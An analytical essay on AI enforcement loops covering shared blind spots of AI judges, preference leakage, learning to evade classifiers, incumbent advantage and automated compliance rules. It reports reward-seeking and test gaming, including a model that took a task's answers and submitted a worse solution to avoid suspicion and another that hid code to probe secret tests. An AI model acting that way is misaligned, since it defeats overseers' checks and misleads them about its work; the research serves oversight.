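The right-hand column applies to a company that has no record of the missed violations and estimates them by comparing its two checkers' results, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If each checker finds 80 violations and 64 of these are the same, the second found 80 per cent of what the first found. If it also finds 80 per cent of all violations, there are 100 in total, and both checkers missed 4. But checkers with the same blind spots find more of the same violations, so the estimate of missed violations falls as the real number rises. At a *k* of 0.5, the company would conclude that both checkers had missed about one violation when they had missed 12.

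*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted error consistency to language models. Its measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers. Under error consistency, two models that always gave different wrong answers would get a perfect similarity score of 1.

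CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each possible answer. If one model gives an option 51 per cent and another gives it 49 per cent, their top answers may differ although the models are nearly identical. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products. The average over all questions replaces *c*_obs. To get *c*_exp, they imagine two independent models that give the correct option the real models' average probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With *m* options, that gives *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1). The formula for *k* then gives CAPA. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA and error consistency are the same.

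### Judges that reward familiar mistakes

Researchers already knew that AI judges tend to prefer their own writing, and the usual precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine AI judges. The judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

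The judges were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, three versions of Meta's Llama, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The largest Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, against 67 per cent for a much larger Llama model. On the multiple-choice form, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 per cent against the Qwen model's 41.

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the judges. Some of this reflects accuracy, since weak models are less similar to a good judge and more often wrong. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones.

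This is likely because a judge without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go on, so an error it would have made itself looks correct. The study didn't establish the cause, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities. The study also used questions with factual answers, whereas an enforcer has to decide whether behaviour fits a written rule. Hall and Thompson's test is the closest to that kind of task, but they have only begun to examine leniency towards models from the auditor's own developer.

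Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller "teachers" that had specialised in the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the teachers' 79.2. The gains were larger on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

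In this experiment, Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but a copy of the student trained on true answers got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9 per cent of these correctly, so it didn't simply copy the teacher's errors. But a consistent mistake, such as marking every leaflet quotation as a violation, is probably easier to inherit than scattered ones.

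Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after correcting for chance. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If this trend continues, a panel of AI judges will become less independent as its members improve.

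All nine judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than the models companies now use as enforcers. The effect was stronger in small judges, which suggests that today's judges may be less biased, but the trend across the 130 models suggests that they may share more blind spots.

### Judges and their students

A judge's preferences can also reach another model through that model's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the model that writes a student model's training data is related to the model that later judges the student. The two can be the same model or belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. One can also inherit from the other, either as a further-trained version of it or by training on its outputs.

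Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started with versions of the smaller models not yet trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included another model's output. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on two standard sets of questions.

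The researchers measured bias by comparing how often a student won when its own teacher judged with how often it won when the other student's teacher judged. If a student wins 62 per cent of comparisons with its own teacher and 38 per cent with the other, its average is 50 per cent, and 62 is 24 per cent above that. The preference leakage score averages this excess across the two students.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6 per cent when the teachers and judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent when they were Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. A score near zero doesn't establish that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, because it compares judges with each other and not with people. Two judges with the same bias would also score zero, however large the bias.

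Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini.

| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author is a student of the judge | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

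In the second row, a Mistral student wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, and the original teacher judged the result. The bias was almost as strong after this extra generation. This is the study's clearest sign that a judge's preferences could persist through several rounds of a loop, although the researchers tested only one extra round.

The score also depends on how the student is trained. The scores in the table come from training students to imitate complete answers. When Li and colleagues instead had each large model choose the better of two answers and trained the student on those choices, the score fell to 5.2 per cent. An enforcement record consists mostly of verdicts, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to training on such records. The higher figures are more relevant when a company uses one model to write examples of good behaviour and a related model to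 grade the result, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, which used Claude models for both jobs.

When asked whether their own student had written an answer, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. Yet a small classifier could identify from a student's answers which of the three teachers had trained it, with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The students had evidently picked up habits of style that influenced the judges, even though the judges did not seem to recognise their students. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Replacing individual words reduced it only to 11.2 per cent.

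Subliminal learning is the transfer of traits from a teacher model to a student model through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student can acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Some of the teachers had closely related colours as their traits (red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion). When the teacher's trait was vermilion, red and scarlet eventually gained more in the student than vermilion did. The study concerns colours and not rule-breaking, but if an enforcer's faults spread in a similar way, testing the next model only for the known fault could miss a related one.

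### Learning the enforcer instead of the rule

Training on verdicts can also teach the governed model to commit the violations that the enforcer misses. Suppose the health company trains its chatbot with reinforcement learning, awarding 1 point for giving a personal dose, because users like such answers, but subtracting 5 points if the classifier flags the answer. Declining to give a dose scores 0. The classifier catches 300 of 400 violations (75 per cent), so a violation scores an average of 1 − 0.75 × 5 = −2.75, which looks low enough to deter the chatbot from giving doses.

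But the average combines two very different scores. The classifier always flags doses in milligrams, so they score −4, and never flags doses in spoonfuls, so they score 1. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to give doses in spoonfuls. Raising the penalty from 5 points to 50 would not change this, because the spoonful answers never incur it. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewarding task success while penalising only detected violations can favour evasion over compliance.

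The chatbot in this example doesn't need a concept of a classifier. It has a habit that happens to score well, and a new classifier that recognised spoonfuls would penalise that habit. A more adaptable model might work out what its current grader checks for and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader, so the term also covers a model that tries to satisfy an enforcer.

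Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader and developer have the same preferences. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed their graders preferred.

They first tried training a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about one party's preferences. This failed because models applied one party's preferences to another. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support European law and adopted that style.

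The researchers then put two parties in direct conflict. One copy of a model read documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and another copy read the reverse. Each position had about 4,600 documents. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the difference between the two copies' behaviour, where a positive difference meant that the copies sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

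They applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

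| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint already broke about 87 per cent of its promises before reading any documents. After learning that the grader valued honesty, it broke only 9 per cent, even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A good enforcer could get good behaviour from such a model, but only while the model believed that the enforcer was judging it and knew what the enforcer wanted.

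These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the public version of o3. Both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect to the later stages of o3's training, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

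### Evidence from newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collected signs of reward-seeking in models from 2026. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic detected internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. One Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An enforcer that looked only for implausibly good results would have passed the worse solution.

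METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's investigators also used Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Its cheating is another reason to check its verdicts, although a model that cheats on a coding task will not necessarily misreport someone else's cheating.

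Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the broader term fitness-seeking for motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Its examples are mostly mundane, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems. It describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent". That seems fair, since models that do these things on some tasks behave well on many others.

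In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it counts against the idea that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

The amount and variety of training may explain the difference. If a developer uses 10,000 practice runs on one task, training can reinforce a trick specific to that task 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the same number of runs evenly over 1,000 tasks, training can reinforce each such trick only ten times, but it can reinforce a habit of finding out what the grader checks in all 10,000 runs.

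*Physics of RL* analyzes this in a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. The less likely it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to let researchers test explanations like this one with numbers, because the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If variety does favour reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because they commonly vary training to stop models from relying on narrow shortcuts. In a famous example of such a shortcut, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because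 the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. Moving the coin around corrects that habit, but a model that tracks the grader would also go wherever the coin was and score full marks.

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to use checks with factual answers, which depend less on the judge's preferences. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and more on writing and programming. A judge with an answer key would also be less likely to approve mistakes it tends to make itself.

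But factual checks do not prevent reward-seeking. Many of the coding tasks used to train models have automated tests that either pass or fail, which gives a model something definite to find and exploit. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples. Many standards also have no answer key. A program can check whether an answer gives a figure in milligrams, but deciding whether it is "tailored advice" takes judgment.

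Some evidence supports using judges from different developers. Preference leakage was much weaker when the model that wrote the data and the judge came from different series of the same family, and a judge from another company should usually be even less closely related. But Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged among models from different developers, so using another developer's model does not guarantee independent errors. It would be better for the company to measure *k* for the candidates and choose a pair with a low value. Neither study tested whether a second judge from another developer catches violations that the first misses in actual enforcement.

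To measure *k* properly, the health company needs violations that it found without either checker. If it tested a second classifier only on violations that its first had caught, the test would leave out the spoonful doses and the pair would appear to have no shared misses. With 50 violations from pharmacists' own reading or outside complaints, two checkers that each missed 10 would share about two misses if independent and all 10 if identical. This small sample would distinguish those extremes, but it would not distinguish a *k* of 0.25 from one of 0.5 with much confidence.

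Human labels can also help correct a judge's known bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, then compared its choices with people's. At first, GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. This gap was 18.3 points when they changed GPT-4's instructions, 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 7.3 when they adjusted its output using a separate set of examples.

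Paraphrasing the answers reduced preference leakage in the researchers' other experiment but raised the difference slightly here, to 18.7. The two experiments used different judges and measures, but the contrast suggests that a company should check any remedy against human labels from its own cases. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and even the best method left a clear bias.

A human-labelled test set works less well on a governed model that recognises it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that its grader and its users wanted different coding styles, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. It would have passed such a test whether or not it was a reward-seeker. Auditors can avoid stating the conflict in the prompt by changing the model's beliefs through training, but outside auditors can do this only if the developer lets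 them train a copy of the model.

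## Whether the loop entrenches incumbents

Rivals may come to depend on an established developer much as outside auditors do. The argument that the enforcement loop entrenches incumbents has four premises:

1. Large firms collect more enforcement records than small ones.
2. More records make better enforcers and better governed models.
3. Standard-setters write rules around what the incumbents' tools can measure.
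4. Rivals cannot get equivalent data or tools.

Rivals can catch up if they can get equivalent tools, however large the incumbents' enforcement records are. If they can't, and regulators judge every product with an incumbent's tool, that incumbent has an advantage even if it learned nothing from its records. Each piece of available evidence addresses only one premise of the argument, and much of the evidence comes from other industries.

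### What a larger record is worth

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an incumbent's enforcer checks 100 million prompts a month and a newcomer's checks 100,000. At the 0.04 per cent rate of self-harm prompts that Markov and colleagues found, the incumbent receives 40,000 such prompts a month and the newcomer 40. If another kind of violation occurs once in a million prompts, the incumbent receives about 100 a month and the newcomer about one every ten months.

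Many smaller firms' products run on a large developer's model, so an incumbent may also hold records about those products, though it doesn't necessarily train on these records.

These counts overstate incumbents' advantage. Flags for rare violations are often wrong, so a newcomer that pays for careful review could end up with better labels than an incumbent that stores millions of unchecked verdicts. Large firms can usually afford more reviewers, but that advantage comes from their capital rather than the loop.

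Economists have studied the second premise for products in general. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) model competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customers' data. They distinguish across-user learning, in which some customers' data improve the product for others, from within-user learning, in which a customer's data improve it for that customer. An enforcer mostly learns across users, but it could also learn that one hospital's nurses may receive doses that the public may not. The hospital would then have to teach a new supplier the same exceptions, which is a reason not to switch.

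In the model, a firm's advantage depends on factors including how much data it has accumulated, what customers believe and the shape of the learning curve. The shape matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that an enforcer trained on *n* correctly labelled violations misses a share 0.10 + 1/√*n* of new ones. The table uses this formula, and in every row the incumbent has 100 times as many examples as the newcomer.

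| Newcomer's examples | Incumbent's examples | Newcomer misses | Incumbent misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 13.2% | 10.3% | about 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 11% | 10.1% | about 1 point |

The hate-speech experiment by Shubeli and colleagues fits this pattern. On average, each of the first 200 human labels improved BERT's score more than six times as much as each of the next 1,800. The experiment stopped at 2,000 labels, so it doesn't show how much the ten-millionth record would improve a system.

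Diminishing returns also start over with each new kind of violation. With 40 self-harm prompts a month, the newcomer may soon have enough to learn from, but it will have almost no examples of a violation that occurs once in a million prompts. A large record is therefore probably most valuable for rare violations and new ways around the rules.

Synthetic examples can replace some of the enforcement record, as they did for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and for HaloGuard, whose developers don't run a large chatbot service. Real traffic can still reveal cases that the rule's drafter forgot, but only if someone notices them. If an incumbent's classifier allows doses given in spoonfuls, for example, its large record will mark those doses "compliant".

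The claim that the loop entrenches incumbents is in some tension with the claim that it amplifies errors. If retraining on its own verdicts makes an enforcer worse, a long record is partly a liability, and a newcomer with a few thousand human labels might overtake the incumbent. Both claims can still be true if nobody outside the incumbent can see the errors, or if regulators treat the incumbent's verdicts as the definition of compliance.

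*Competing Bandits* (2020) makes the best theoretical case for worrying about even a small lead. It criticises the usual argument from diminishing returns for considering how a firm learns in isolation. When firms compete for users, a slightly better product attracts more of them, which brings in more data and improves the product further. In the paper's model, a small data advantage can grow until one firm has most of the market.

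Enforcement records can have this effect only if people choose a chatbot partly because its enforcer is good. A hospital might, since wrong refusals waste its staff's time. Many individual users probably won't notice how good the enforcer is, and some would prefer one that misses more violations. So the effect should be weaker than for a search engine, where better results benefit almost all users. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that even in ordinary markets, network effects from data are usually weaker and less likely to lock customers in than the standard kind, where a product is more useful because other people use it.

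Better training methods might also make a large record less valuable by letting firms train models on fewer examples. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) accepts that this seems to help small firms most, but argues that large firms could gain more overall. They tend to have more of the other things that make a better model valuable, so the same improvement can earn them more. In that case, size would entrench incumbents, and enforcement records would contribute little.

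### Who writes the standards

Most of the evidence on the third premise comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and private standards bodies work out the technical details at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it, the authorities presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the AI standards.

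Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the committee's members for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who said online that they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the count. The count may overstate the share of consultants and company staff, because they have more reason than most to advertise their membership.

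The European Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority of the committee's experts. But in February 2026 it cited a questionnaire, launched by the committee in March 2025, that found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

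The figures may be compatible. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count described themselves as independent, the industry share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. The dispute would then be about whose interests the consultants represent, which they don't have to declare publicly.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. But Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its EU grants average €1.65 million a year for all its standards work.

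None of this shows that the committee writes standards around incumbents' tools. The closest evidence comes from Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and that companies submit their internal policies as input. A company can comply more easily when the standard is closer to its own policy. If it already had an enforcer trained on that policy, the enforcer would also need less retraining to apply the standard.

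But the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice over standards that set enforceable requirements. A vague standard may suit an incumbent, but it gives an automated enforcer little to check. Successful lobbying for vague standards would therefore tend to weaken the enforcement loop.

Some of the pressure for measurable rules comes from the Commission. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests that can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The requirement is sensible, but drafters who need such tests will probably start with existing ones, many of which large developers built.

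The Commission can also reject a standard. It considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the two used "risk" in different senses. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration in the Commission's handling of the standards. She found that standards undergo meaningful review before approval, but urged more transparency. When the Commission replied to her inquiry in February, no standard written for the AI Act had yet gained legal effect, so the premise could not be tested on a finished European standard.

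Evidence about lobbying is broader but less specific. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that members of the European Parliament held 66 per cent of their meetings on AI in the first part of 2023 with corporate interests, and senior Commission officials held 86 per cent of theirs with them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent policy proposal had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. These numbers are good evidence that industry has access to lawmakers and influence over the research they read, but they don't establish that any rule matches a particular company's enforcer.

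### Getting the tools elsewhere

The fourth premise is the weakest at present. A newcomer can download a ready-made classifier such as HaloGuard. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify content under any written policy the user supplies. The health company could give such a model its rule on doses and have a basic enforcer working in a day, without any enforcement records.

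Contracts are a more serious obstacle for firms that want to sell enforcers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used terms that forbid customers from using their systems' output to develop competing models. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 made an exception for classifiers, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. Under terms like these, the health company could train its own enforcer on labels from GPT, but a start-up could not do the same and sell the result to hospitals. The start-up could instead use a downloadable model with a more permissive licence, though probably with some loss of quality.

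Enforcement records are harder to obtain than classifiers. A downloaded classifier comes without the recent attempts to evade it, the appeals against its decisions, or the borderline cases that reviewers argued over. Companies could pool these records, but *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) explains why they might not. In its model, firms learn either from their own use of a technology or from a common stock of every firm's experience. Competition can make firms better off keeping their experience to themselves, even where pooling would benefit society. The outcome depends largely on how long additional experience keeps adding something new.

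### The case that automation helps small firms

Compliance is expensive even without automated enforcement, and the cost burdens small firms much more than large ones. In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said that updating a privacy policy may cost a start-up about $5,000 in legal fees, when its average spending is about $55,000 a month.

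Complying with AI rules can cost much more. Marino and Lane cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of system under the EU AI Act, and they expect automated compliance to foster competition by removing a barrier to entry. If automation cut a €400,000 bill to €4,000, a firm with an annual budget of €2 million would save about 20 per cent of its budget, compared with about 0.02 per cent for a firm with a budget of €2 billion.

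In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) takes this argument furthest, predicting that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations so close to zero that lawmakers should treat it as nothing. Compliance, he argues, is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, such as reading rules, summarising documents, assessing risks and writing reports, and language models already do much of this. He finds that AI can at least partly automate every obligation in the AI Act that critics call burdensome. Cheap consultancies would then use AI to serve small businesses that could never afford a compliance department.

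This is a strong argument against the idea that rules on AI inevitably favour large firms. If Ohm is right, a newcomer doesn't need years of enforcement records to comply, because it can hire a service that has learned from many clients. But his definition of "compliance burden" leaves out the changes a rule requires in the product. The health company could produce its reports for almost nothing and still have to pay to retrain its chatbot.

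Ohm also acknowledges that running AI agents costs money and that compliance with rules requiring people to consult one another can't be fully automated. He warns that cheap compliance might tempt lawmakers to write rules too complex for people to understand. Every firm would then need an AI tool to follow the law, which would be good for small firms only as long as they had a choice of tools.

A German case shows how obligations can grow as AI improves. The law requires website owners who opt out of automated copying to do so in "machine readable" form, and a court in Hamburg considered whether ordinary prose qualifies. The court reasoned that it does, because current AI can read prose. This helps small website owners, but anyone who copies from the web may now need an AI system that can understand every site's terms.

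### Rules that wait for a checker

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, agree with much of this but expect larger costs to remain. AI can't replace people where a rule requires human testers, and it can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release. They also point out that lawmakers have to decide what to regulate before the cheap tools arrive.

Their solution is an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. As an example, they imagine a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it substantially easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated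 system existed that

- could decide whether a model was covered,
- wrongly included no more than 1 per cent of uncovered models and wrongly excluded no more than 1 per cent of covered ones,
- was available to every regulated firm on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per model, and
- produced a readable summary for further human review.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these figures only as illustrations. The price cap and the fair-terms condition would help newcomers directly, since current tests of this kind rely heavily on human experts and may be too expensive for a small firm. The limits on error would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a checker misses no more than 1 per cent of covered models, a tester would need to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss, and far fewer than 300 may exist. Developers could create more for testing,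 but incumbents are best able to do so safely, and they would then supply the evidence used to decide when the law begins.

A checker that met both limits could still produce many wrong flags. If ten of 1,000 models were covered, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten more. The summary for human reviewers would therefore matter, as would having reviewers who didn't work for the vendor.

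In a footnote, O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a malicious actor could use such a checker as a reward signal to train a model that can engineer pathogens. The actor would reward the model for producing what the checker was built to detect. An ordinary developer could do the opposite and train its model to pass the check, but the model might learn the checker's blind spots.

The price cap makes either kind of training expensive for customers, since ten thousand evaluations at $10,000 each would cost $100 million. A vendor that also developed models would pay only its own computing costs, so it could tune its models to the checker far more cheaply than its rivals could. Releasing the checker for anyone to download would remove that advantage but also give the malicious actor unlimited use of the checker.

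A trigger also gives toolmakers some control over when a rule takes effect. Rozenshtein asked why developers would build a tool that would bring regulation into force. O'Keefe replied that antitrust law would probably forbid them from agreeing not to build one, that outsiders could build one on top of an existing model, and that downloadable models were not far behind the best. Frazier suggested adding a deadline, such as 18 months or three years, after which the rule would apply anyway. A deadline would remove most of the incentive to hold a tool back, but some firms might have to comply before a cheap tool existed.

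### When an approved tool becomes the rule

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that properly use an approved compliance tool. In its mildest form, regulators would inspect those firms less often. In a stronger form, they would presume the firms had complied unless someone proved otherwise. In the strongest form, using the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care, and nobody could sue the firm for negligence. Firms that manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information would lose the protection.

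This could help an entrant a lot. The entrant would pay the same fee as an incumbent and get the same protection, without first building an enforcer or persuading a regulator that its own methods work. Its lack of enforcement records would matter much less.

But suppose the only tool regulators approve for medical chatbots is the health company's classifier after the bad retraining, which flags every leaflet quotation. A newcomer's chatbot that quotes leaflets accurately, as the written rule allows, fails the check. The newcomer can give up the protection and argue its case, or train its chatbot to refuse. Most small firms would probably choose the refusals. The health company's own chatbot already refuses, because it was trained on the same classifier's verdicts. In this case the error in the record gives the incumbent an advantage, because a competitor has to give up the protection to offer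 quotations that the rule allows.

The strength of the protection affects how long such an error lasts. If the presumption is rebuttable, a patient harmed by a spoonful dose can still sue and show that the tool missed a violation. If it is conclusive, that case never reaches a court, and the loop loses one of its few sources of outside reports.

Safe harbours also revive the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. When Rozenshtein raised it, Frazier answered that automated compliance doesn't necessarily reward firms for a result or relieve them of other obligations. That is a fair reply for a tool that only compiles reports, but a safe harbour does reward firms for a result.

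O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to keep the market for these tools competitive, perhaps by approving tools only if several vendors qualify. Their main concern is that a few dominant vendors could charge too much and leave the benefits to richer firms. Having several vendors would also give the newcomer a chance to find a tool that recognised leaflet quotations. But this might not work if the vendors had trained their tools on one another's verdicts or built them on the same base model, because the tools could then make many of the same errors. Firms could also shop for the most lenient tool, so regulators would need to test every tool against human judgments that no vendor had supplied.

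On present evidence, the need for legal approval is more likely to entrench incumbents than the size of their enforcement records. A newcomer without a large record can download a classifier or write its own training examples, but neither gives it legal recognition.

### Telling the loop apart from size

The firms with the most enforcement records often also have the most computing power, money and customers, so their success alone proves little about the loop. A useful experiment would be to train the same base classifier on 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million enforcement records, using the same amount of computing each time, and test all three on cases labelled by independent experts. If performance kept improving at sizes only an incumbent could reach, that would support the second premise, while no improvement with more records would count heavily against it.

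A rich newcomer would provide another test, because it has capital and computing power but no enforcement records. If its enforcer matched the incumbents' within a few months, the lack of records could not be much of a barrier. If a small, old firm had an unusually good enforcer for its budget, that would suggest the lack of records was a barrier.

Rule changes offer a natural experiment. When a company or regulator substantially rewrites a standard, old verdicts lose some of their value, but computing power doesn't. If the incumbents' lead in enforcement shrinks after a rewrite and grows again as new records accumulate, the records are probably responsible.

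Regulators could compare an approved tool's false-positive rates by firm. They would need products from both incumbents and newcomers that independent experts had judged compliant. If the tool wrongly failed 2 per cent of the incumbents' products and 10 per cent of the newcomers', it would be favouring products that resembled its training data. Computing power alone would not explain the difference if the experts found the products equally good.

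Researchers would find it harder to test whether a standard follows an incumbent's tool, because they would have to compare successive drafts with the policies and tests that companies submitted. The European Commission argues that it must refuse public access to JTC 21's preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

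## Why human correction may come later

An AI enforcer's errors do harm until someone corrects them. The correction lag is the time this takes. Someone has to notice the error, reverse the decision, change the rule if its wording was at fault, and remove the error's effect from every model trained on it. A company can finish one of these steps in a minute and take years over another.

| Stage | What ends it | The health company's leaflet error |
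|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone recognises the verdict as wrong | A reviewer sees that the reversed flags all concern leaflets |
| Reversing the decision | The person affected gets the answer or the account back | A reviewer clears the flag |
| Changing the rule | New wording or instructions exclude the error | The drafter lists "quoting a package leaflet" as permitted |
| Removing the effect from models | No model in use still behaves as if the verdict were right | The company retrains the classifier and the chatbot, then tests both |

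### Removing an error from a trained model

Ordinary appeals have no equivalent of the last stage, in which later systems are trained on the verdict. When a court overturns a parking fine, the driver gets the money back and the case is closed. The warden may make the same mistake again, but nobody has trained other wardens on this one's records. Human institutions do pass errors on through training manuals and legal precedents, but those are texts, and a lawyer can look up which later judgments cite an overruled case. A verdict used in training slightly changes millions or billions of numbers in the model that also store everything else it has learned, so nobody can look up which ones to change back.

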